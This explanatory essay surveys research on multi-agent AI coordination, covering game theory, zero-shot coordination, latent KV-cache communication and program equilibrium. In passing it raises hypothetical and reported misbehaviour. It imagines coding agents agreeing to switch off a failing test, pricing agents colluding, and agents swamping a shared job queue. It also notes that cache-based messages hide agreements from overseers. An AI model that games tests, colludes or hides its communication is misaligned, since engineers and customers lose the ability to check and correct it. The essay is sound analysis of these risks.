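# Whether AI systems coordinate better with each other than with people, and why human behaviour complicates multi-agent deployment

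## What is being claimed, and how could it be tested?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions towards a goal, such as a program that writes code, bids for advertising space or drives a car. In a multi-agent system, several agents act in the same setting and each agent's choices affect the others' results. A mixed team has at least one person and at least one AI agent working on the same task. Some researchers expect AI agents to coordinate better with one another than with people, because agents can exchange messages quickly, may share the same training and might one day inspect each other's code, whereas human behaviour is hard to model. This matters for deciding whether to keep a person in a process that agents could run without one. It also matters for safety, because agents that coordinate well with each other but badly with people could end up making arrangements that leave people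 out.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests coordination in software development by giving two coding agents the same program and asking each to add a different feature. For example, one agent changes how the program handles images when saving data, while the other adds a backup function to the same step. Each agent sees only its own assignment, but the two can message each other at any time. A tool then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. The researchers checked beforehand that the features can coexist, so the task doesn't force the agents into conflict.

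An engineer may also be involved, either editing one of the files herself or assigning the work to the agents. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes workers whose role shifts towards dividing tasks among AI agents and monitoring the results. The engineer may rename a function without telling anyone, or answer an agent's question an hour after the agent has guessed. She may also notice that both features touch the same ten lines, even if neither agent has.

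### Coordination, cooperation and two kinds of problem

Coordination here means choosing actions that fit together, whether or not the parties' interests agree. Cooperation means acting for joint benefit when a party could gain by not doing so. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen illustrate the difference with driving. Drivers coordinate when they settle on which side of the road to use, and they cooperate when they keep to that side even though crossing over would get them past a slow lorry.

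*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the temptation with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard two-player game. Two players who both cooperate get 1 each, and two who both defect get 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. Defecting earns a higher score whatever the other player does, so predicting the other's move perfectly would not help the players cooperate, but a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does would. The two coding agents face no such temptation as long as each counts as successful only when both features work. If each were scored only on its own feature, it may benefit from overwriting the other's changes.

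Not all papers make this distinction in the same way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "miscoordination" when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and "conflict" when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Khatua and colleagues reserve "cooperation" for work towards a shared goal in which one party may help with another's job. Because the terms vary, anyone comparing results across papers has to look at the payoffs in each task.

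Even with no conflict of interest, coordination problems come in two forms. In a matching problem the parties do well by making the same choice. Suppose that agents A and B must each decide how to store dates, and the program works only if they decide alike (the first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second B's):

| | B stores dates as text | B stores dates as numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **A stores dates as text** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
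| **A stores dates as numbers** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a spreading problem the parties do well by making different choices. Here two bugs need fixing, and the pair gets credit only if it fixes both:

| | B fixes the login bug | B fixes the search bug |
|---|---|---|
| **A fixes the login bug** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A fixes the search bug** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

On paper the two tables are nearly the same object: swap B's columns and one turns into the other. They come apart once the parties choose by the same rule. Two copies of a program that receive identical inputs and use no randomness will always choose alike, which earns them 1 every time in the matching problem and 0 every time in the spreading problem. Two parties who each pick at random among ten options match one time in ten and differ nine times in ten. Likeness between partners, which many people count as the great advantage of machines,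 therefore helps or hurts depending on the task. (Real coding agents have different assignments and some randomness in their output, so the effect is rarely this stark.)

### What a partner has to know

People usually solve matching problems by convention. A convention is one of several workable ways of acting together, and it works because everyone expects others to follow it. Driving on the left is no better than driving on the right, but a driver who knows the local convention can predict which side thousands of strangers will drive on.

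Communication can serve the same purpose if the parties have common ground, meaning knowledge they share and know they share, including what their words mean. Dafoe and colleagues note that every signal is meaningless without any common ground, and that more complex messages require more of it. Scuba divers can communicate with a few hand signs, but an engineer who tells an agent to "leave the old behaviour alone" relies on much more common ground.

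Both devices help a party form a partner model, a prediction of what its partner will do in each situation. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, observe that an accurate model of a person would make working with that person a much simpler problem. The agent would only have to learn a best response, the behaviour that scores highest against the predicted actions.

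Developers often train agents without any such model of people. In self-play, an agent trains or is tested with copies of itself. In cross-play, it is tested with partners it did not train with. Hu and colleagues use a toy example to show how much the two results can differ. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers, and they earn 1 point if they choose the same one. Agents that train together soon settle on one lever and earn 1 point every time. Agents from separate training runs also settle on levers, but nothing in the game distinguishes one lever from another, so two of them choose the same lever about one time in ten and earn 0.1 points on average.

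If one lever pays 0.9 while the other nine still pay 1, the worse lever is the only one that two strangers can both single out. If both choose it for that reason, they earn 0.9, compared with an average of about 0.11 if they pick at random among the other nine. Ordinary self-play leads agents away from the worse lever, because an agent practising with its own copy can always do better by agreeing on a lever worth 1. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) argues that self-play produces behaviour highly adapted to one partner, and that the resulting arbitrary conventions can prevent agents from coordinating with humans.

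### One claim or three?

The claim that AI systems will coordinate better with each other than with people began as an assumption in arguments about AI risk. Yudkowsky (2022) gave a strong version in *AGI ruin*, arguing that people could not take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human), for example because people cannot reason reliably about such systems' code. He thought twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. Contributors to LessWrong, the forum where *AGI ruin* appeared, have questioned the assumption, partly because people resemble one another at least as much as similarly trained AIs do, and partly because having a system's code is far from understanding it. That dispute was not about today's coding agents, so evidence from them bears on it only indirectly.

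Dafoe and colleagues had already treated this as a research question. They compared cooperation among machines, among people and between the two, and expected the dynamics to differ. Machines might exchange more information and make more rational decisions, but they might also depend on partners who behave in a narrow range of ways. Dafoe and colleagues report that self-driving cars that performed well around other autonomous vehicles struggled with the assertiveness of human drivers, even when it was as slight as inching forward at a junction.

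That example contains several claims at once, and it helps to write them separately. Let S(X,Y) be the average score that X and Y reach together on one fixed task, under the same rules and time limit. The claims are then:

- AI pairs do better than mixed pairs: S(AI,AI) > S(AI,human).
- AI pairs do better than human pairs: S(AI,AI) > S(human,human).
- Human unpredictability causes the difference between S(AI,AI) and S(AI,human).

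AI pairs can outscore mixed pairs without outscoring human pairs, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose AI pairs score 80 out of 100. If mixed pairs score 60 and human pairs 90, AI systems work better with each other than with people, but human pairs do better still. If mixed pairs score 90 and human pairs 60, AI pairs outperform human pairs, but an AI system does better with a human partner than with another AI system. The AI pairs' score alone is therefore not enough to tell these cases apart. A low score for mixed pairs is not enough either, because the task may be hard for everyone.

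Even all three scores together would not settle the causal claim. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports generally lower scores for human-AI pairs than for AI pairs in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen, and attributes the difference to the participants' varying experience of the game. That explanation may well be right, but it combines two effects. Inexperienced players are slow and make mistakes, which would lower the score with any partner. A group of players with mixed experience is also harder to predict, and only this second effect is relevant to the causal claim.

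An experiment could pull them apart by giving the agent a better partner model and changing nothing else. Write AI* for the same agent with an accurate prediction of its human partner, as accurate as the data allow. The gap then divides into two amounts:

S(AI,AI) − S(AI,human) = [S(AI,AI) − S(AI*,human)] + [S(AI*,human) − S(AI,human)]

The right-hand bracket is the loss that better prediction would recover. The other bracket combines differences in skill and speed with the part of human behaviour that no model can predict. An experimenter could estimate the skill component by pairing the agent with a program that is as slow and error-prone as the person but perfectly regular in its habits.

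"Unpredictable" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a person acts erratically, doing different things in the same situation for no discoverable reason, or that she acts quite regularly but follows conventions the agent didn't encounter in training. If human pairs do well on the task, that gives some support to the second reading, because those people evidently predict each other well enough. This agent's difficulty in predicting them would then depend as much on the agent as on their behaviour.

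Joint scores can also hide individual skill. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes an Overcooked study in which the agent could complete most of the task alone. Human pairs improved as they worked out shared strategies, while in the mixed pairs the agent's high starting level masked any learning by the person. A strong mixed score in such a task may come almost entirely from one partner's work. Reporting what each party achieves alone would reveal this. Khatua and colleagues made such a comparison by giving both features to a single agent, which in most cases did markedly better than two agents sharing the work.

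### Which AI, and better for whom?

S(AI,AI) depends on which AI systems are paired. In the lever game, it is 1 for copies and 0.1 for agents from separate training runs. Copies of one model and systems built independently by different companies therefore need separate tests, because an average over both would describe neither. Self-driving cars from rival manufacturers, for example, meet at junctions without having trained together, while a company that starts fifty instances of one coding model is running near-copies.

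A mixed pair's score depends just as much on which AI is playing, so no single figure can summarise how well AI plays with people. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, analysed recorded games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and rely on hints about their own. With three different AI partners, people chose cards that looked about equally risky from the literal content of the hints, but their plays failed between 14.4% and 34.4% of the time, depending on the partner.

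The same study is rare in covering human pairs, mixed pairs and AI pairs in one game, but it does not supply the three scores that the claims require. Its human pairs came from an online platform whose community publishes a system of conventions, its mixed pairs from an earlier experiment with other players, and its AI pairs from simulations with another set of agents. Its main measure is how much less often plays failed than the literal hints would predict, not the game score. A clean test would need to rotate the same agents and comparable people through all the pairings.

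A high S is a success only for the parties whose results it includes. If two shops' pricing agents learn to keep prices high together, they coordinate well, but their customers pay more. Hammond and colleagues call this collusion, meaning unwanted cooperation in a setting meant to be competitive, and list it as a failure alongside miscoordination and conflict. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that greater skill at cooperating can harm people outside the group. The coding agents could do something similar on a small scale by agreeing to switch off a test that neither can pass. Their changes would then merge without trouble, and the engineer would discover only later that the test was off.

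## What does fast communication between machines make possible?

Speed is the most easily measured reason to expect AI agents to coordinate better with each other than with people. Agents that write quickly can exchange more messages before they have to act, so each can share more of what it has observed. Once they all have the same information, they can follow one plan for the whole group, as if a single agent were making every decision, and none of them has to guess what a partner will do. A slow writer in the group delays the exchange of information and therefore the shared plan.

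### How many exchanges fit before a deadline?

A message takes as long as the delay before the sender starts plus the time the sender needs to produce it. If T is the time available, d the delay, L the length of a message and r the rate at which the sender produces text, the number of messages that fit one after another is

N = T / (d + L/r)

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, 100 tokens are roughly 75 words. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the performance of AI models, lists a top output speed of 54 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a delay of 2.46 seconds at the model's low-effort setting. The top speed comes from a different setting, so the model may write a little more slowly at low effort. At these figures, a 100-token message takes about 4.3 seconds, and two such agents could send 139 messages in ten minutes,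 enough for 69 exchanges of one message each way.

An engineer who replaces one of the agents might read 240 words a minute, speak 150 and type 40. These are round assumptions that include no time for thinking. She takes 19 seconds to read a 75-word message and nearly two minutes to type one of the same length, so she and the agent complete four exchanges.

However, much of that advantage depends on d. Artificial Analysis reports almost the same output speed for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at the extra-high effort setting, 54.1 tokens a second, but a delay of 31.30 seconds before the answer begins, presumably because the model reasons first. The table shows the number of complete exchanges in ten minutes.

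| Agent | With another such agent | With an engineer who types | With an engineer who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 69 | 4 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra-high effort | 9 | 3 | 7 |

In ten minutes, two agents that reason at length before each message can complete nine exchanges, and one such agent can complete seven with an engineer who speaks instead of typing. Writing speed hardly matters when agents reason for that long. The engineer's availability matters more, because if she takes an hour to answer, she completes no exchanges in the ten minutes, however fast she types.

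Agents can also write programs that send messages for them, which removes most of the delay. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through, but these messages gave the other agents no information. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

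### Why free communication makes planning easier

The formal result behind the argument concerns a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a mathematical description of a team that acts over a series of steps. At each step the world is in one of a finite number of states, and each agent receives its own, possibly incomplete, observation of it. Each agent then chooses an action based on everything it has observed so far. The actions together determine how likely each next state is and produce one reward for the whole team. Solving the problem means finding a set of plans, one for each agent, that gives the highest expected total reward.

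Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents over a limited number of steps. It is therefore among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time, which multiplies with each addition to the problem's size. No method can solve every case in polynomial time, which grows far more slowly. The same problem for a single agent with incomplete observations is PSPACE-complete, which is still hard, but known methods can solve it in exponential time. The version with several agents most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

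The proof shows where the extra difficulty comes from. It uses a huge square grid and a set of tiles, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Two agents who cannot communicate each see the coordinates of one randomly chosen square and name a tile for it. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that clash for neighbouring squares. Because neither knows which square the other has seen, they can be sure of never losing a point only if both have memorised the same valid tiling of the entire grid. The difficulty lies in working out whether such a tiling exists. If they could tell each other their coordinates, they would need only two tiles that suit those two squares, which they could look up in a list. Communication lets the agents settle only the situation they face, instead of needing a convention that covers every situation that might arise.

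Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, generalised this observation by adding messages to the model. If messages may carry a cost, the problem stays NEXP-complete. If they are free, it drops to PSPACE-complete, the same level as the single-agent problem. The proof has two steps:

- Each agent sends its complete observation at every step. The team cannot lose by this, because agents who know more can always act as they would have acted knowing less.
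- All the agents now have the same history of observations. A planner can therefore treat them as one agent that receives every observation and chooses every action.

If the pooled observations always reveal the exact state of the world, the problem becomes easier still, and a computer can solve it in polynomial time.

These results concern the worst-case difficulty of finding the best plan, but a team can do well with one that is merely good. Planning can also be easier without communication. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) showed in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that the problem drops to NP-complete, a much lower level of difficulty, when the agents' pooled observations reveal the state and each agent's actions and observations concern only its own part of the world. Two coding agents working in unrelated files come close to meeting these conditions, unlike two agents editing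 the same ten lines.

### Which assumptions fail when a person joins?

Pynadath and Tambe's simplification holds only if the team members want the same thing, share one model of the task and know that they share it, and remember everything they have seen and heard. Messages must also arrive instantly and without error, take no resources to send, and be able to carry a member's whole observation. Pynadath and Tambe note that real settings rarely meet these conditions.

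An engineer working with AI agents breaks nearly all the assumptions behind fast coordination between machines. She would need hours to type out what she can see on her screen, what she remembers from last year's outage and what a customer has just told her, and by then the agents would have moved on. Every message takes time from her other work. She and the agents may also disagree about what the program is for without either side noticing.

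Members of the idealised team never have to announce what they are about to do, because they all have the same information and joint plan and can work out each other's next actions. An engineer who decides for herself how to proceed isn't following a plan that the agents can compute, so she would have to communicate her intentions as well as her observations. A good partner model could reduce how much she has to communicate, since an agent that predicts her actions correctly doesn't need to be told about them.

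AI agents meet these conditions better than she does, but not fully. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, for example in hiring or in buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one were known only to individual members. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, while groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent that had all the facts scored close to 100%. The groups could have pooled their information in a few seconds, but most failed to share it or act on it.

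### Text, protocols and internal states

Most language-model agents communicate in ordinary text, which lets them discuss anything and lets people read along. Structured protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2024) and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A, 2025), add a fixed form to the text. Fixed forms suit requests with a clear input and output, and Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools that take such requests. Agents do less well as long-lived equals with their own goals.

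*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why protocols will not be enough. Nobody can define a protocol in advance for every situation, or force agents under other people's control to use it. A fixed format also does not settle what its contents mean. Two agents can exchange correctly formatted coordinates while one reads rows as columns, as happened in one of the paper's mazes.

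A more radical approach does without text. Most language models are transformers, which compute two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at each layer. The model stores these in a key-value cache (KV cache) so that it can use them to process later tokens without computing them again. When one model writes to another, the sender converts its internal state into text one token at a time, and the receiver builds a new cache from that text. Several research groups have tried passing the sender's cache directly to the receiver instead.

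Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, did this with agents running on the same model. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. Instead of choosing a word, each of the first three feeds the output of its last layer back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps. It then passes its entire cache to the next agent, which places it in front of its own. Only the solver writes text, and the method needs no extra training.

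Across nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, agents exchanging caches were on average 2.8% more accurate than agents exchanging text in this arrangement, and 4.6% more accurate in another where specialists reported to a summariser. They finished about four times as fast in both. On one set of school mathematics problems, exchanging caches saved a lot of time but improved accuracy only slightly over text. An 8-billion-parameter model working alone got 81.1% right in 449 seconds, agents exchanging text got 92.3% in 1,739 seconds, and agents exchanging caches got 93.8% in 543 seconds.

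Different models store information in different forms, so one model's cache has to be translated before another can use it. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network for each pair of models to translate the sender's cache and add it to the receiver's own. In a timing test with two very small models, the sender took 1,312 milliseconds to write an 80-token analysis, while merging the caches took 90. Total time per question fell from 1,596 to 445 milliseconds. With three different senders, average accuracy was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than with text.

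Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, object that this method requires both models to have read the same material, whereas agents usually know different things. Their translator sends a summary of what the receiver lacks. In early experiments it was 8.5 times as fast as text, and one version took up 13 megabytes, compared with 956 for Cache-to-Cache. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) avoids training by taking a weighted average of the two caches. At best, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points and the receiver began answering 12.2 times sooner than with text.

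### Does the receiver use what the sender passes on?

The extra numbers in a transferred cache might help the receiver in some general way, whatever question they came from, so a higher score doesn't prove that the receiver used the sender's information about the question. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving the receiver a cache that the sender had produced for a different question. If the receiver relied on information specific to the question it was answering, its accuracy should have fallen.

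On ordinary test questions, which the receiver could solve alone, giving it the cache from a different question barely changed its accuracy. With the system built by Zou and colleagues and an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school mathematics was 93.68% with either the right or the wrong cache. On medical questions, the wrong cache lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while a cache filled with zeros lowered it by 14.7. The receiver evidently benefited from having a well-formed cache, but it made no detectable difference which question the cache came from.

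The result reversed when only the sender had the necessary facts. Cheng and colleagues invented pairs of nonsense names and code words, showed them to the sender and asked the receiver about them. With the right cache, the same model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had seen irrelevant facts instead, the model got about a quarter right. Given another question's cache, it chose the answer that fitted that cache about 64% of the time, so it was clearly using the cache it received.

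The released version of Cache-to-Cache did not pass the same test, because the right cache did not reliably do better than the wrong one. A third system, KVComm, which sends the cache from only some of the model's layers, had an effect roughly a tenth as large as the full cache. Cheng and colleagues tested one configuration of each system on made-up facts, so other versions may do better. So far, the clearest evidence that a cache can carry private information comes from copies of one model. There is much less evidence for agents built by different companies, which most need a common language.

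### What does speed leave unsolved?

Models take time to read messages as well as to write them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how long models take to begin answering as their input grows. For two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the delay rose more and more steeply with input length. A long conversation therefore increases d in the formula above and allows fewer exchanges.

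Large groups reach this limit quickly. If 100 agents each post a 100-token message every round and read every message, each agent's input grows by 10,000 tokens a round. In the 28th round it passes 272,000 tokens, above which OpenAI doubles its input price, according to Epoch AI. Even in pairs, messages take up effort that agents could put into the task, as happened with the coding agents in *CooperBench*.

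A faster channel doesn't ensure that words or numbers mean the same thing to both models. Copies of one model can use each other's caches because they represent information in the same way. Fu and colleagues translated one model's cache for use by a different model. Average accuracy was only 20.7% when the translation replaced the receiver's own cache and 44.9% when it was added to that cache, so the receiver still needed its own representation of the question to make use of the other model's.

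People also have to be able to check what agents agree on. Two fast agents can exchange 139 messages in ten minutes, which come to more than 10,000 words and would take the engineer about 43 minutes to read. Anthropic points out that present institutions rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough. Designers can slow the agents down or ask for summaries, and if the agents communicate in text, people at least have a complete record to return to.

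Caches leave no such record. Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" that turns an agent's internal steps into readable text, which helps trace errors. But they estimate that one internal step of an 8-billion-parameter model can hold up to 377 tokens of text. If that is right, a complete transcript of 40 steps would run to about 15,000 tokens, and any version short enough to be useful would omit most of the content. Fu and colleagues say the absence of text may be an advantage because it limits the exposure of private material. It would also keep the engineer from seeing that two agents had agreed to switch off a failing test.

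## Do shared training and readable code make machines better partners for each other?

Agents need fewer messages if each can work out what the other will choose. This looks easy for copies of one model, because each can predict its partner's choice well from what it would do itself. Programs might also read each other's code before acting, so that one can base its behaviour on what the other's code will make it do. A more speculative idea is that two AI systems could build a joint successor and hand everything over to it, leaving no separate parties to coordinate. People can do very little of this, either with machines or with each other.

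### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested whether groups of up to 1,000 agents can agree on an arbitrary choice. All the agents in a group ran on the same model and began evenly split between two options with meaningless names. The researchers then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others currently supported, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier turns, and their instructions did not mention reaching agreement.

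To describe a group's position, let m be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. An even split gives m = 0, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent picked the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, which differs between models, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so that m = 0.2. At β = 1, the next agent picks that option about 60% of the time, which matches the majority's current share, so the lead tends to hold steady. At β = 3.75, the value whose predictions matched GPT-4 Turbo, the next agent picks it 82% of the time and the lead grows quickly.

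A growing majority doesn't guarantee unanimity, because even when all the others agree, an agent has a chance of roughly e^(−2β) of picking the other option on its turn. A group of N agents therefore makes about N × e^(−2β) stray choices per round, and it can reach unanimity only if this number is below about one. That gives the condition β > ½ ln N, the same threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive from the size of random fluctuations. A group of 30 needs a β of about 1.7, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5.

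For most models, β falls as the group grows, so each has a group size beyond which agreement is practically impossible. De Marzo and colleagues put that limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. More capable models generally had higher limits. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku did not reach it in any.

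These limits are weak evidence about shared training, because no group mixed different models. Since nearly all the models follow the same curve, a mixed group of strong majority-followers might agree just as readily. Each agent could also see everyone's latest choice, and only one agent moved at a time, so unlike players of the lever game, none had to guess what the others would choose. The options also had to be meaningless. When De Marzo and colleagues called them "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the pattern no longer held.

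The comparison with people is even looser. De Marzo and colleagues compared the agents' limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that one person can maintain about 200 personal relationships. But no people took part in the experiment, and a crowd of more than 200 people watching a running tally might well agree. In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo said the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

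Agents can also agree on an option that they would not have chosen alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction between models can magnify individual preferences or overturn them. According to City St George's, a London university, Llama agents individually preferred one word in a pair, but groups of six or more converged on the other. A test with five of those agents would have missed the reversal. The group size at which the outcome became effectively certain ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. ScienceAlert points out that, in software, agents could keep choosing an inefficient design just because it is already common in the code.

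### What a small correlation does to a large group

In a spreading problem, the same tendency to agree does damage. Suppose that 100 agents each decide whether to send a job to a shared server now or wait. Each sends with probability p, and r is the correlation between any two agents' choices, which is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always choose alike. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the variance of the total number of jobs, A:

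Var(A) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent agents. The bracket adds a contribution from every pair, and 100 agents form 4,950 pairs, so even a weak correlation can raise the variance substantially. With p = 0.5 and independent choices, the variance is 25 and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 5. A correlation of r = 0.1 raises the variance to 272.5 and the standard deviation to about 16.5.

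Average demand is 50 jobs in both cases, but if the server can take 60, independent agents overload it about 2% of the time and the correlated ones about 26%, assuming that totals follow a bell curve. A test on two copies would hardly reveal the problem with running a hundred, because a correlation of 0.1 only raises the chance that a pair chooses alike from 50% to 55%. For a pair, that is a small gain when the agents need to match and a small loss when they need to spread out.

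Anthropic observed this kind of similarity in several of its tests in August 2026. When 30 agents running on the same model began building a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". This would have worked very well if the agents had needed to meet on one branch without communicating. In another test, agents were each asked to create something impressive on their own, and over half built either a ray tracer, which simulates light to draw images, or a compiler that could translate its own source code. Although the agents could share their plans, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. The agents that swamped a job queue with requests had also all come up with the same tactic.

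Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all run on its models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. This forecast is plausible, but Anthropic did not test it by giving 30 human programmers the same brief.

Mori and Johnson tested language models on a small version of the server problem. Three or four agents shared a supply of one or two units, and in each of 30 to 100 rounds every agent decided, without communicating, whether to request a unit. An agent gained a point for requesting when the supply was sufficient or for holding back when demand was too high, and otherwise lost a point. Four agents deciding by coin toss would overload a supply of two units in 5 of 16 possible cases, or 31.25% of rounds on average. Groups of smaller models overloaded the supply in 53.8% of rounds,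 and groups of larger models in 72.5%.

How often the agents made requests explains the overloads in Mori and Johnson's measurements better than correlated reasoning does. Mori and Johnson blame correlated reasoning because agents that see the same recent history may spot the same pattern and act on it together. But in groups of three agents with the same personality description, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Three "optimists" sharing one unit overloaded the supply in 89% of rounds, but their high request rate was enough to cause this without correlation. They requested the unit about 90% of the time, and three independent agents with that habit would overload the supply in 97% of rounds. Three "risk-averse" agents caused overloads in 25% of rounds, almost exactly the rate for three agents that each request at random one time in three.

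Agents can also be alike in sharing a bias, and copies of an over-eager agent repeat its error. This problem needs a different remedy, because the optimistic agents would still have asked too often if their choices had been more independent. The gap between larger and smaller models is also uncertain, since the runs differed in the agents' personalities and in how much randomness the researchers added.

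When correlation is the problem, designers can often remove it easily. Mori and Johnson suggest letting a language model set the probability of a request and leaving each decision to a random draw. Another method is to number the copies and give them all one rule, such as "add your number to the branch name" or "use the server in the minute that matches your number". The copies will all apply the rule in the same way, so their similarity then helps them coordinate. But somebody has to assign the numbers, which is easy for one company's agents and harder for agents from rival firms that meet on a public road.

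### Programs that read each other

Similar agents do not necessarily cooperate. In one of Anthropic's tests, agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. An agent playing against its copy has a reason to cooperate only if the copy's cooperation depends on its own. One way to arrange this is to let the agents read each other's code.

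In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who each submit a program instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the other's text before it acts. One such program, called the matching program here, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

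| | B hands in the matching program | B hands in "always defect" |
|---|---|---|
| **A hands in the matching program** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A hands in "always defect"** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If A submits the matching program, B gets 1 by submitting the same text. Any other text makes A's program defect, which leaves B with 0 at best, and −0.5 if its own program cooperates. B can no longer get 1.5 by defecting while A cooperates. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair of matching programs is an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and no court enforces a promise. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so the players still need some reason to expect the cooperative text from each other.

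The arrangement is fragile because it depends on the exact text. If two developers have the same idea but one names a variable differently or adds a space, their programs defect against each other. Developers need a convention for the wording, because those working independently have no more reason to write identical code than separately trained agents have to pick the same lever.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. Two FairBots seem bound to get stuck, since each one's cooperation depends on the other's, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves the circle:

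- Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
- If a proof of P exists, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. It follows from the code that if P is provable, then P is true.
- The proof system can carry out that reasoning itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
- A proof of P therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

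Two FairBots cooperate even if their code is written in different styles. A defector cannot exploit FairBot as long as the proof system proves only true statements, because FairBot will never find a proof that the defector cooperates. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, although defecting would earn more (1.5). Barasz and colleagues describe a more elaborate program that defects in that case. Their proofs put no limit on how long a program can search, but a real program has to stop at some point.

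### Can neural networks read each other?

Both results concern programs whose behaviour can be predicted by reading their code. A large language model consists of fairly short code applied to billions of numbers, and reading those numbers reveals little about what the model will do. Sceptics therefore compare AI systems that read each other's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. Leskelä notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that researchers can predict little from the complete wiring diagram of a worm with only 302 neurons, despite years of work. She adds that people share an evolutionary history and have adapted to social life, so they may be better at appearing trustworthy to one another than AI systems with different origins.

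However, agents can sometimes use each other's code without understanding it. Two agents could check that they have identical weights (the numbers fixed in training) and identical instructions, much as Tennenholtz's program compares texts. This suits copies of one model, if each can confirm what the other is running. It doesn't help agents from different companies, and even two copies on the same job usually have different instructions, like the pairs in *CooperBench*.

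An agent that has another's weights could also run a copy of it on test cases, which nobody can do with a person. This may be machines' clearest advantage here. But a language model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions and on what it has read so far, and the other party can withhold both. A capable model might also recognise the test and behave differently. And if each agent simulates the other before choosing, each simulation contains another and neither agent finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust Program Equilibrium*, solved this for simple programs by giving each one a small probability of cooperating without simulating the other, so the chain of simulations eventually ends.

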